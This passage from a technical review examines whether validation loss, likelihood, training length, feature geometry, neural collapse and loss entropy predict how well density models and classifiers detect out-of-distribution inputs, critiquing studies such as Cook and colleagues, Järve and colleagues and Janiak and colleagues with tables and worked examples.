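In another experiment, they narrowed the networks that compute s and t, which makes it harder to copy pixel values from one part of the image to another. As the networks narrowed, the density of the digits fell while the density of the clothing images stayed about the same, so a developer could not have told from validation loss that the narrowest networks were the best detectors. Narrowing also helped with faces as ID data and house numbers as OOD data, but the house numbers still had a slightly higher density than the faces.

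Changing the input to the flow helped more. Kirichenko and colleagues passed the images through a network trained on ImageNet and trained flows on the resulting 1,792 features. The flow trained on CIFAR-10 detected SVHN with an AUROC of 73%, and flows trained on faces or house numbers scored close to 100%. Kim and colleagues emphasise the number of dimensions for tabular data, but it cannot fully explain the improvement here, because 1,792 features is not much smaller than the images' 3,072 dimensions.

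### Choosing between density models by their likelihood

A direct test of the proxy is to train several density models on the same data and compare their likelihoods with their AUROCs. Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, did this with pictures of clothing as ID data and handwritten digits as OOD data. They compared an ordinary Gaussian with three flows, and they used validation data to decide when to stop training the flows:

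| Model | Mean log-density, ID test data | Mean log-density, OOD data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 294 | −31 | 86.5% |
| Small masked autoregressive flow | 613 | −517 | 91.8% |
| Large masked autoregressive flow | 1,749 | 1,267 | 73.5% |
| Block neural autoregressive flow | 1,906 | 1,943 | 50.0% |

A developer choosing by likelihood would pick the last model, which detects OOD data no better than chance. The selection regret is 42 points, the largest possible with these four candidates, and the rank correlation is −.8. Going from the small to the large autoregressive flow raises the log-density by 1,136 nats on ID data but by 1,784 on OOD data.

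The 50% may even overstate detection performance, because Just and Ghosal computed the AUROC from a logistic regression on the log-densities. The regression can reverse their direction, which would hide an AUROC below chance.

They then rotated the data so that the axes lined up with the main directions of variation. A rotation does not stretch space, so the log-densities before and after are comparable. The last model's ID log-density fell by 500 nats, to 1,406, yet its AUROC rose to 83%. When they kept only the 100 most important directions, the flow with the highest likelihood was also the best detector, with an AUROC of 99.1% compared with 97.8% for the other two flows.

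These results cover only a few models on one pair of datasets, and the failure is not universal. Just and Ghosal got an AUROC of 100% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN from the Gaussian and from both autoregressive flows. But the clothing results show that likelihood can improve greatly while detection performance is lost completely.

### A flow that was best after one epoch

Using features from a trained classifier avoids many of the problems with pixels, but it does not always make likelihood a better proxy. Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, found a clear counterexample. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to 92.1% accuracy and froze it. They then scaled each image's 512-feature vector to length 1 and trained a Glow flow on these vectors.

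With SVHN as OOD data, the AUROC fell from 96.1% at epoch 0 to 84.4% at epoch 999. Epoch 0 seems to mean the end of the first pass through the data, since the one-epoch model in the main results has almost the same AUROC. The log-densities of training, validation and OOD images all rose during training, but ID and OOD images became harder to separate.

The AUROC peaked long before the validation loss began to rise. Between those two points, detection got worse as the validation loss improved, so ordinary early stopping would have kept a checkpoint from long after the peak.

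Cook and colleagues stress overfitting as a cause. By epoch 999, the log-densities of the validation images had drifted away from those of the training images, towards those of the OOD images. A developer can see this drift without any OOD data, so it might work as a warning sign. But they did not test whether it indicates when to stop training, and the decline had started well before the usual sign of overfitting, a rising validation loss.

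The shape of the features may also help explain how the validation loss can improve greatly without any benefit to detection. Vectors of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere, which has no volume, so a flow can keep raising their density by concentrating probability more tightly around the surface. Halving the thickness of this layer adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the log-density of every vector on the sphere, whether ID or OOD. If the classifier's features also hardly vary in 300 other directions for both ID and OOD images, halving the thickness in all of those directions adds another 208 nats to both. These equal gains would not by themselves explain a falling AUROC, because they leave the ranking unchanged.

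### Testing the one-epoch rule

Cook and colleagues recommend undertraining the flow, and they report all their main results after a single epoch. The flow isn't trained on OOD data, but tracking the AUROC on OOD images is how they found that stopping early helps. They also note that the best number of epochs depends on the OOD dataset, the flow and the classifier. A developer who adopts their rule is therefore relying on the OOD data Cook and colleagues used, instead of the developer's own.

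The results on ImageNet are mixed. These are the AUROCs with two classifiers, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer Swin-T:

| OOD data | Flow, ResNet-50 | ReAct, ResNet-50 | Maximum softmax, ResNet-50 | Flow, Swin-T | ReAct, Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 98.2% | 90.4% | 80.5% | 92.9% | 85.5% |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 81.8% | 96.4% | 88.4% | 92.2% | 90.0% |
| SUN (scenes) | 78.6% | 94.4% | 81.6% | 82.0% | 81.5% |
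| Places (scenes) | 72.5% | 91.9% | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.3% |

With ResNet-50, the flow is about 8 points better than ReAct on textures but 15 to 19 points worse on the other three datasets, where even maximum softmax probability does better than the flow. With Swin-T, the flow and ReAct are close on those three datasets. The table doesn't separate the effect of stopping training after one epoch from the effect of using a flow at all, so longer training might have made the ResNet-50 results better or worse.

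The amount of training in one epoch also varies between datasets. ImageNet has about 26 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, and Cook and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower for ImageNet.

The rule would probably have made detection worse in at least one other case. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) also describes a flow trained on features from five stages of a finished classifier. Of the training lengths tested, 100 epochs gave the best results, with AUROCs of 93.8% and 84.6% on two medical benchmarks, compared with 88.4% and 83.0% after 10 epochs.

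In the study by Cook and colleagues, other choices mattered at least as much as training time. Scaling the features to length 1 raised the AUROC on iNaturalist with ResNet-50 from 49.8% to 81.8%. Validation loss could not have guided this choice, because the densities of the original and scaled vectors are not comparable. This is an example of the dependence on coordinates that Le Lan and Dinh describe.

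Cook and colleagues also compared three flow designs. The AUROCs on SVHN were 92.1% for RealNVP, 97.0% for Glow and 96.9% for Residual Flow, which usually achieves the best likelihoods of the three. On CIFAR-100, whose images are much more similar to those in CIFAR-10, RealNVP had the highest AUROC at 86.3%, followed by Glow at 85.9% and Residual Flow at 80.3%. They conclude that better density estimators are not necessarily better detectors. But they judge the density estimators by how well these designs usually fit data, not by validation losses from the same experiment.

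Finally, they trained a flow on the features of each of 80 ImageNet classifiers and looked for properties of the features that predict the flow's AUROC on textures. The AUROC tended to be higher when images of the same class had similar features (r = .72) and lower when the features were spread widely over the sphere (r = −.68). A developer can measure both properties with labelled ID images. Similarity within classes was unrelated to the classifier's accuracy (r = −.02), while spread tended to be higher in more accurate classifiers (r = .50). Textures are the OOD data on which this detector does best, so these correlations may not hold for unknown classes that resemble the known ones.

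### Immature models and a different score

Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, also argue for stopping training early, but their main score uses gradients of the log-density rather than the log-density itself. For each layer of a Glow flow trained on pixels, they calculate the gradient of an input's log-density with respect to the layer's weights and take the logarithm of its squared length. They flag inputs whose values are unusual compared with those of ID data. The idea is that a trained model would have to change more to accommodate an unfamiliar input.

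With house numbers as the training data, the AUROC for single images was higher after 10 epochs than after 250. For example, it fell from 98.3% to 90.9% when the OOD data were small ImageNet images. There were large exceptions, in which longer training raised the AUROC. A flow trained on those ImageNet images detected house numbers with an AUROC of 89.5% after 40 epochs and 99.9% when fully trained. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and small ImageNet images as OOD data, the AUROC was 58.9% after 100 epochs and 70.0% at the end of training.

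The early checkpoint that Montazeran and Köthe report varies from epoch 1 to epoch 150, depending on the ID dataset and on whether they score images singly or in groups of five. This suggests that they picked it after seeing the OOD results, which would favour early checkpoints. Many of the differences between checkpoints are also tiny, and a flow trained on traffic signs and tested on house numbers scores 95.8% at both.

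They do give one result for the plain log-density, which agrees with Cook and colleagues' result. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC against traffic signs fell from 63.1% after 50 epochs to 55.0% after full training.

### Models that need long training

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report the opposite pattern. They trained diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data, on the features of ResNet-18 classifiers. A trained diffusion model defines a smooth path from each input z(0) to a point z(T) in a Gaussian "prior" distribution. The log-density has two terms, as in a flow:

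log p(z(0)) = log p_T(z(T)) + (accumulated stretching along the path).

They call the sum the exact likelihood and the first term the prior likelihood. At epoch 59, the exact likelihoods of ID and OOD data were inseparable, while the prior likelihoods had begun to separate. The exact likelihoods had separated too by epoch 1,999, so a developer who stopped training early because of the results with flows would have had a detector that couldn't tell ID from OOD data.

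Järve and colleagues also compared the diffusion model with three simpler density estimators on the same features. The table shows AUROCs on near-OOD and far-OOD data:

| Density model | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far | ImageNet-200, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, exact likelihood | 87.3% / 91.7% | 76.2% / 79.4% | 52.2% / 63.8% |
| Single Gaussian | 69.2% / 75.4% | 70.5% / 67.2% | 70.9% / 77.2% |
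| Mixture of Gaussians | 62.9% / 64.8% | 63.6% / 75.1% | 64.9% / 65.8% |
| Kernel density estimate | 59.6% / 60.8% | 55.3% / 55.3% | 50.7% / 50.8% |

Järve and colleagues conclude that better density estimators are generally better detectors, except on ImageNet-200. The diffusion model does clearly win on the two CIFAR datasets. But the table compares types of model without giving their validation likelihoods, and its two Gaussian rows are evidence against the conclusion. A Gaussian mixture can always reproduce a single Gaussian, and they chose 20 to 50 components by tuning on held-out data, so the mixture very probably had the better validation likelihood. Yet the single Gaussian was the better detector in five of the six comparisons.

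They suspect that the diffusion model used on ImageNet-200 was too small or poorly trained. Its validation loss might have shown this, but a developer would have had little to compare it with.

Longer training also helped in *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler, 2025), which predicts when a neural network that solves physics problems will make large errors. One network predicts how a wave develops from its initial state x. A separate diffusion model estimates the joint density of x and the prediction y, which equals the density of x multiplied by the density of y given x. A low joint density suggests that either the input or the prediction is unusual.

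They examined checkpoints of the diffusion model from epochs 100 to 500. The median log-density of the training data stayed near zero for about 150 epochs and then rose until about epoch 400, when it levelled off together with the validation loss. Over the same period, the relationship between density and prediction error became much clearer, and the plots for epochs 400 and 500 are nearly identical. Stopping training when the validation loss levelled off would have worked well.

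Validation loss is a useful guide here for training the diffusion model, but the densities do not help choose the network that makes the predictions. Raonić and colleagues tested three networks with the same diffusion model, and one had both higher densities and larger errors than the other two. Raonić and colleagues therefore advise against comparing densities between networks.

*Flow Mismatching* (2026) detects defects in pictures of manufactured objects, using a model that learns the velocities along a path between noise and data. Its score is a discrepancy between velocities, not a likelihood. Detection improved rapidly early in training, then stayed level up to epoch 2,000.

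### Why the results conflict

| Study | Input to the density model | Score | OOD data | Effect of longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook and colleagues | Classifier features, scaled to length 1 | Log-density | House numbers | Early peak, then decline |
| Montazeran and Köthe | Pixels | Mainly gradient size | Other image datasets | Often equal or worse, sometimes much better |
| *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* | Classifier features from five stages | Flow-based | Unfamiliar medical images | Better at 100 epochs than at 10 |
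| Järve and colleagues | Classifier features, standardised | Log-density | Other image datasets | Separation appears late |
| Raonić and colleagues | Physical state and prediction | Joint log-density | Waves with changed parameters | Better until validation loss levels off |

The simplest explanation is that detection improves and then worsens during training, and the studies cover different parts of this curve. Epochs are a poor measure of how far along the curve a model is. On a CIFAR dataset, 59 epochs in Järve and colleagues' set-up are about 23,000 training steps, whereas Raonić and colleagues' full 500-epoch run had about 8,000. Järve and colleagues also show the separation at only two stages, so detection could have peaked between them.

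The type of model also matters. Diffusion models learn to handle heavy noise first and fine detail later. The exact likelihood adds up contributions from every noise level, so poorly learned fine detail can distort the sum early in training. A flow's log-density is not a sum over noise levels, and the flow on CIFAR-10 features evidently learned enough in a single epoch to flag house numbers.

Cook and colleagues and Järve and colleagues both used features from a ResNet-18, so the input space alone does not explain the conflict. It does affect whether density is a sensible score. Järve and colleagues prove that ranking inputs by ID density gives the best possible AUROC if the OOD data are spread uniformly over the region in question. This is because the ideal score is the ratio of OOD to ID density, and when the OOD density is constant, only the ID density affects the ranking. Features may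 come closer to this condition than pixels, where OOD images can cluster in regions where smooth images lie, but a developer cannot check the condition without OOD data.

The physics problem was probably easier because of the kind of OOD data it used. The inputs that Raonić and colleagues' detector flagged were mostly rougher than the training data, and density models tend to give rough inputs a low density anyway. House numbers are smoother than CIFAR-10 photographs, so a density model trained on the photographs' pixels tends to give house numbers a higher density, which makes them harder to detect.

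The studies support using validation loss to reject a density model that is still improving quickly, at least if it is a diffusion model, but not to choose between models that have all learned the data reasonably well.

### Using one term, or correcting the sum

If the sum of the two terms is unreliable, one term alone might be a better score. In Järve and colleagues' experiments, the prior likelihood beat the exact likelihood on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200. Its AUROC was 89.4% versus 87.3% on CIFAR-10's near-OOD data, and 71.1% versus 63.8% on ImageNet-200's far-OOD data. On CIFAR-100, the exact likelihood was slightly better. The prior likelihood also became useful earlier in training, so the best time to stop training depends on which likelihood the detector uses.

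Another approach corrects the log-density for the complexity of the image. Serrà and colleagues measured complexity as the image's file size after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-density was stronger than −0.9, so compressed size alone would detect OOD images about as well as the density model. In a controlled test, Serrà and colleagues made random noise images progressively simpler by averaging neighbouring pixels, and the log-density rose at each step.

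Their corrected score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x),

where L(x) is the compressed size and both quantities are in bits per pixel value. High values indicate OOD data. For example, a familiar photograph with a negative log-density of 3.5 bits and a compressed size of 5 bits has S = −1.5. A house number with 2.5 and 3 bits has S = −0.5. The house number has the higher density, but the corrected score still ranks it as more unusual, because the model does not improve on the compressor by as much.

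For Glow, the correction raised the AUROC on SVHN from 8.3% to 95.0%, and on CIFAR-100 from 58.2% to 73.6%. It needs no OOD data, and its only setting is the choice of compressor. Serrà and colleagues also observed that larger models tended to detect OOD data better with the corrected score. If larger models also have better likelihoods, validation loss could be a more useful proxy with this score, but they call for a closer analysis.

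The correction is less dependable on a wider range of data. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* compares several scores from one type of flow on ten pairs of datasets. The table gives AUROCs for three of the pairs and the average over all ten:

| Score | CIFAR-10 vs. SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs. faces | Digits vs. clothing | Average of ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-density | 2.6% | 63.5% | 97.9% | 61.3% |
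| Complexity correction | 79.4% | 62.5% | 34.1% | 77.3% |
| Typicality of the transformed point | 93.4% | 37.8% | 0.6% | 69.6% |
| Log-density after adding noise | 99.2% | 98.3% | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| Similarity to ID features | 99.5% | 98.9% | 100.0% | 98.8% |

The third score uses only the base distribution and compares the distance of z from the centre with the typical distance, √d. It works very well on the first pair and fails almost completely on the third pair, where the ordinary log-density is excellent. Choosing between the terms therefore requires guessing whether the OOD data will be simpler or more complex than the ID data.

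The fourth score comes from the paper's own method of raising the entropy of unfamiliar inputs. The method adds more noise to images whose features are less similar to those of the training images, then computes the log-density. But on nine of the ten pairs, the similarity that controls the noise is at least as good a score by itself. Giving the flow only the noise also works about as well as the full method. The good results therefore come mainly from the pretrained network that measures similarity, and they give little reason to use the flow's likelihood as a proxy.

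### Losses that combine classification and density

Some methods train with a classification term and a density term at once. *FlowCon* (2024), for example, trains a flow on the features of a pretrained classifier with the loss

L = L_con + λ L_flow.

The first term is lower when images of the same class lie close together and images of different classes lie apart. The second is the flow's negative log-likelihood, and λ sets its weight. A developer watching only the total could miss large changes in the terms. With invented numbers and λ = 0.1, a run might look like this:

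| Epoch | Classification term | Density term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 60 | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 4.5 | 0.50 |

The total is flat, although the classifier has improved a lot and the density model has become much worse at describing familiar data. Which checkpoint looks best also depends on the weight, even though the networks are the same for every weight. With λ = 0.2, the totals are 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95, so the first checkpoint looks best. With λ = 0.05, they are 0.45, 0.35 and about 0.28, so the last one does.

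No published study appears to track the separate terms of such a loss against AUROC during training. The results for single objectives give no clear rule either. Zhu and colleagues found that detection can get worse while the classification loss improves, and Cook and colleagues found the same for the density loss. Plotting the terms separately takes little effort and would at least show that the three checkpoints differ, but it would not show which of them is the best detector.

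## Measures built to replace accuracy and loss

Several research groups have looked for measures that are more closely linked to OOD detection than validation accuracy and loss are. One candidate from the comparisons of classifiers is how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones, but it seems useful only for detectors based on confidence. For detectors that measure distances between features, the obvious thing to measure is the shape of the feature space.

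### The geometry of the features

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, studied detectors based on the Mahalanobis distance. For an input with feature vector z, the distance to class k is

MD_k(z) = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k),

where μ_k is the average feature vector of the class and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features around their class averages. The detector flags an input if even the nearest class is far away.

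The matrix Σ⁻¹ divides each squared deviation by the usual variance in that direction. If familiar features have a variance of 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another, a deviation of 2 adds 2²/4 = 1 to the distance in the first direction and 2²/0.25 = 16 in the second. Deviations therefore count most in directions where familiar images hardly vary, so the same formula can work well on one network's features and badly on another's.

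Janiak and colleagues compared publicly available image models, with ImageNet as the ID data, and found that the average FPR95 over five OOD datasets ranged from 25% to 57%. Accuracy predicted FPR95 poorly. For example, a vision transformer with 83.5% accuracy had a worse FPR95 (43.3%) than one with 78.5% accuracy (35.7%).

They then looked for properties of the ID features that track these differences and settled on two. The first is local intrinsic dimensionality, m, which estimates in how many directions the data vary around a typical point. If r_1 to r_k are the distances from a point to its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the estimate at that point is

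m = −1 / [(1/k) Σ_j log(r_j / r_k)].

In a high-dimensional space, most of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so most of a point's nearest neighbours are almost as far away as the farthest of them. Four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an estimated dimension of m = 1.7, while distances of 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4 give m = 8.5. Janiak and colleagues used 50 neighbours and averaged over the dataset.

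The other property is the within-class spectral slope, s. It is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the features' variances around their class averages, sorted from largest to smallest. Variances of 8, 4, 2 and 1 halve at each step, so their logarithms fall by log 2 and |s| is 0.69. Four equal variances give a slope of zero.

Networks with a lower product m|s| tended to detect OOD images better, both with the ordinary Mahalanobis distance and with two variants. Janiak and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Classes have to be compact if features vary in few directions locally, but they can be looser if features vary in more directions, because OOD inputs then have more directions in which to differ from the training data.

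This explains why m and |s| might compensate for each other, but not why a low product should be good. Janiak and colleagues associate a steep slope with tight classes, yet for a given m, a steeper slope raises the product. The slope also stays the same if all the variances shrink by the same factor, so it describes the shape of a class and not its size. It seems safer to treat the benefit of a low product as a pattern in these networks than as a consequence of the theory.

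### Using the product to choose a setting

Janiak and colleagues use the product to choose how strongly to rescale the features before computing distances. They replace each feature vector z by

z / ‖z‖^β,

which keeps its direction and changes its length from ‖z‖ to ‖z‖^(1−β). Vectors of length 4 and 9 keep their lengths if β = 0, get lengths 2 and 3 if β = 0.5, and both get length 1 if β = 1. A negative β exaggerates the difference. The best β varied widely between networks and OOD datasets, so no fixed value is right for all of them.

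Their rule picks one β per network from ID data alone. These are the average FPR95 values for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, first for the 12 networks in the main results and then for all 21 in the full results:

| Setting | 12 networks | 21 networks |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 (original features) | 37.2% | 40.4% |
| β = 1 (all vectors scaled to length 1) | 36.0% | 37.6% |
| β chosen from the product | 35.3% | 37.2% |

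The improvement over the original features is useful, but most of it comes from rescaling itself rather than from the rule's choice of β. Compared with always using β = 1, the rule gained 0.7 points on the 12 networks and less than 0.1 points on the other nine. It did better on 13 of the 21 networks, equally well on two and worse on six.

The rule has only a small advantage, and it chooses β in an odd way. It averages the products at the two ends of the range of β, then picks the value in between whose product is farthest from that average. This is meant to find a turning point rather than the lowest product, even though a lower product goes with better detection across networks.

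Suppose the products for β = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 are 10, 14, 19, 16 and 12. The two end values average 11, so the rule picks β = 0, where the product is highest. If the products are instead 20, 15, 11, 14 and 18, the end values average 19, and the rule again picks β = 0, where the product is lowest. Most networks in the study had curves like the first, so the rule usually picks a high product. In the comparison between networks, however, a low product was the good sign.

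Janiak and colleagues respond that a correlation across networks at β = 0 need not determine the best β within one network. This is the same distinction that made accuracy misleading for checkpoints. Their more detailed explanation concerns instability, which they define as the variance of log MD over ID inputs. The logarithm of the distance is the sum of two parts:

- Size, the logarithm of the squared length of the deviation from the class average.
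- Stretch, the logarithm of the factor by which Σ⁻¹ magnifies that deviation, which depends on its direction.

Changing β affects the variance of both parts, and the two partly cancel because long deviations tend to have low stretch. The total can therefore rise or fall with β, depending on the network. It rose for a vision transformer and fell for networks from the BEiT and CLIP families.

To connect instability with the product, the paper approximates instability by a weighted sum of log m, |s| and a measure of how far the log-variances depart from a straight line. It fits the weights separately for each network, so a high product can occur with high instability in one network and low instability in another.

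This makes the change of direction plausible, but it doesn't show that detection should be best at a turning point. The approximation is also loose. Its median rank correlation with instability was .54, with an interquartile range of .67, even though its weights were fitted to the same curves. Like Cook and colleagues' one-epoch rule, this rule needs no OOD data to run, but its designers could see FPR95 curves for their own networks, which may have helped them find it.

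They also measured the gap in FPR95 between the chosen β and the best possible one. This gap tended to be smaller than for β = 0 or β = 1 on all five OOD datasets, and very large gaps were less common. They show these results only as box plots, so it is hard to say how much of the achievable improvement the rule captures.

The product also doesn't help choose the detector. On one network from the EVA-02 family, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance with the chosen β had an FPR95 of 50.6%. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to the average of all the ID features, had an FPR95 of 36.7% on the same network without rescaling.

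### Neural collapse

The product describes variation within classes but ignores how far apart the classes are. Neural collapse concerns both. It is a pattern that appears when a classifier continues training after it has almost stopped making mistakes on the training set. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, list its four properties:

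- NC1: the features of each class concentrate around the class average.
- NC2: the class averages, measured from the overall average, become equally long and as far apart as possible.
- NC3: the weights of the last layer line up with the class averages.
- NC4: the classifier in effect chooses the class with the nearest average.

If the lesion classifier were fully collapsed, the angle between any two of its eight class averages would be about 98 degrees (a cosine of −1/7).

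The usual measure of NC1 is roughly the variance within classes divided by the variance between classes, divided again by the number of classes. Lower values mean stronger collapse. For two classes with averages of +1 and −1 and a variance of 0.25 within each, the variance between classes is 1, so NC1 is 0.25/2 = 0.125. If the variance within each class shrinks to 0.01, NC1 falls to 0.005.

Collapse could help detection because tight classes leave more empty space for unfamiliar inputs. *NECO* (2023) gives some evidence for this: it found that OOD features become closer to perpendicular to the ID class averages late in training. A developer cannot monitor that angle without OOD data, because computing it requires the average of the OOD features, but could monitor NC1 in the hope that the two are correlated. *Unpacking Softmax* (2025) found that training with a high softmax temperature, which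 divides the logits by a larger constant, produces more collapsed features and better detection with the NECO detector.

There are also reasons to expect collapse to make detection worse. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that collapse concentrates the features' variation in a few directions that separate the known classes, and that this causes detectors to miss unfamiliar inputs with a simple geometric structure. Within single training runs, Zhu and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues saw detection get worse late in training, which is when collapse sets in.

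Harun and colleagues tested the link by comparing the layers of one network, a VGG17 trained on 100 ImageNet classes. NC1 and FPR95 had a correlation of .77, so layers with more collapse tended to be better for detection. This is useful for deciding which layer to take features from. However, layers of one network differ in many ways besides collapse, and most developers have to choose between whole networks.

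Their other experiments allow a rough test of that choice. They added a small "projector" before the final layer to encourage collapse, and they trained several versions of it. The table lists six versions of VGG17 in order of collapse, with the FPR95 of the energy score averaged over eight OOD datasets:

| Version of VGG17 | NC1 | ID accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider projector | 0.320 | 86.5% | 69.7% |
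| One-layer projector | 0.375 | 87.1% | 87.4% |
| Main version (two layers, fixed weights) | 0.393 | 87.4% | 65.1% |
| Trainable projector | 0.498 | 84.9% | 74.0% |
| Main version without scaling features to length 1 | 0.579 | 87.3% | 68.9% |
| Ordinary network, no projector | 0.766 | 87.8% | 94.9% |

A developer choosing the lowest NC1 would get an FPR95 of 69.7%, less than 5 points from the best. One choosing the highest accuracy would select the ordinary network, whose FPR95 is almost 30 points worse than the best. NC1 is the much better proxy here, but only because it rules out the ordinary network. Among the five versions with a projector, stronger collapse goes with slightly worse detection (NC1 and FPR95 have a rank correlation of −.3), and a developer choosing the highest accuracy would get the best detector of the five.

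The ordinary network is an odd baseline because it does no better than random scores, which would give an FPR95 of 95%. An ordinary ResNet-18 in the same study is even worse, at 97.4%. Collapse also fails to explain the results for a small vision transformer. Harun and colleagues' method lowered the transformer's FPR95 from 90.2% to 83.2% while its NC1 rose from 2.47 to 2.75, so detection improved as collapse weakened.

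### Predicting which detectors suit a network

Collapse may be more useful for choosing a detector than for choosing a network. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) tested whether eight measures of collapse, computed on training data, predict which of 22 detectors do well. They trained VGG-13 networks in three ways and fine-tuned vision transformers, using four small or medium-sized image datasets.

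They began with a Mantel test, which compares two sets of distances. For each pair of networks, they calculated how much the collapse measures differ and how much the detector rankings differ. The correlation between these differences was .63, .62 and .37 for the three ways of training VGG-13, and .70 for the transformers. Detectors therefore tend to rank similarly on networks with similar geometry. After controlling for ID performance, the correlations fell to between .32 and .59 but remained significant.

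Here, the degree of collapse changes which detectors are competitive, whereas Harun and colleagues claim that collapse improves detection. Detectors that compare an input with class averages or decision boundaries did better on strongly collapsed networks, while those that use gradients or try to reconstruct the features did better on weakly collapsed ones.

For each detector, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then fitted a logistic regression that uses the eight measures to estimate the probability that the detector is among the best. They shortlisted every detector with a probability of at least 50%. They fitted the regressions on VGG-13 networks and applied them unchanged to ResNet-18 networks.

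They measured regret as the gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best of all 22, using an error measure called AUGRC (lower is better) instead of AUROC. The table compares the shortlist with CTM, the strongest single detector, and with random shortlists of the same size:

| OOD data | Predicted shortlist | Always CTM | Random shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.93 | 2.08 | 1.46 |
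| Mid | 0.88 | 3.56 | 1.38 |
| Far | 0.50 | 2.57 | 1.43 |

The predictor's shortlist has 55% to 80% lower regret than CTM, which is the comparison Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier emphasise. This comparison favours the shortlist, because it contains about eight detectors and is scored by the best of them. Even a random shortlist has much lower regret than CTM. Compared with random shortlists, the predictor reduces regret by about 36% on near and mid data and 65% on far data. That is a real improvement, but a developer without OOD data has to choose one detector, and the study doesn't measure the regret of a single choice.

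The predictor also fails to transfer to less closely related networks. On 47 ImageNet models and on the fine-tuned transformers, it did about as well as a random shortlist. The transformers' result is probably due in part to their degree of collapse, which hardly varied. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that the measures select detectors well only among closely related convolutional networks.

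The method also relies on some OOD data. It needs none for the new network, but it learned which detectors are good from OOD results on VGG-13. *MetaOOD* and *M3OOD* (2025) similarly learn from the past performance of detectors on benchmark datasets. All three depend on the new problem being similar to the old ones.

### Loss entropy

Another group of measures comes from outlier detection, where the task is to find unusual examples in a dataset that already contains some. *EntropyStop* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses one such measure to decide when to stop training. Its main model is an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs each example. The reconstruction error is both the training loss and the detector score, and a high error indicates an outlier.

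Their measure, loss entropy, depends on how evenly the total loss is spread over the examples. If ℓ_i is the loss of example i, then

u_i = ℓ_i / Σ_j ℓ_j and H = −Σ_i u_i log u_i.

Consider a dataset with three ordinary examples and one outlier, listed last:

| Stage of training | Losses | Mean loss | Loss entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing learned | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 1.39 |
| Ordinary examples learned | 1, 1, 1, 5 | 2 | 1.07 |
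| Outlier learned too | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1.39 |

With losses of 1, 1, 1 and 1, each share of the total loss, u_i, is 1/4, and the entropy is log 4, or about 1.39. With losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the shares are 1/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 5/8, and the entropy falls to about 1.07. The outlier stands out only in the middle stage of training, where the entropy is lowest. The mean loss keeps falling after that, so a developer who relied on it would train for too long.

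The method relies on a network's tendency to learn ordinary examples first, which Huang and colleagues call inlier priority. Ordinary examples dominate the average loss because there are more of them. They also resemble each other, so an update that reduces the loss on one usually helps with the others, while outliers produce conflicting updates.

After each training step, the algorithm records the entropy on a fixed sample of the data. It accepts a new minimum only if the curve has fallen fairly smoothly since the last one, and it stops when no new minimum has appeared for a set number of steps. Huang and colleagues also prove that, under several assumptions, when AUROC improves, the probability that entropy falls is above 50%. This is a weak guarantee, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

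On 47 tabular datasets, using entropy to decide when to stop training raised the autoencoder's average AUROC from 74.1% to 76.8%. Average precision, which is higher when a detector ranks true outliers near the top, rose from 29.9% to 36.4%. Training took about 8% of the usual time on average. The method also had a higher AUROC than two ensembles of autoencoders, which took far longer to train.

The results are less consistent for individual datasets. Entropy and AUROC had a strong negative correlation on just over half of the 47 datasets, and a weak or positive one on the rest. On some of the remaining datasets, AUROC barely changed during training, so there was little to predict and stopping early did no harm. On others, many examples labelled as ordinary had higher losses than the labelled outliers, so low entropy showed that the network had singled out a minority, but not the labelled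 outliers.

Huang and colleagues also applied the method to other models and compared the chosen step with the best one in each run. These are the average AUROCs:

| Model | Best step | Step chosen by entropy | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDP (predicts random distances) | 79.8% | 75.4% | 73.5% |
| NeuTraL (learns transformations of the data) | 75.8% | 70.1% | 69.3% |
| DeepSVDD (one-class network) | 74.7% | 67.9% | 63.7% |

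The chosen step had a regret of 4 to 7 points, compared with 6 to 11 for the last step. For RDP, however, average precision was slightly lower with the chosen step than with the last one (34.3% versus 35.0%), so whether the method helped depends on the performance measure.

The method also works less well on outliers that resemble ordinary examples. An earlier paper on it, *Unleashing the Potential of Unsupervised Deep Outlier Detection through Automated Training Stopping* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), reports limited effectiveness for "local" outliers, which lie at the edge of the normal data and are the closest equivalent to near-OOD inputs. Training on these outliers changes the network in much the same way as training on ordinary examples, so it learns both together.

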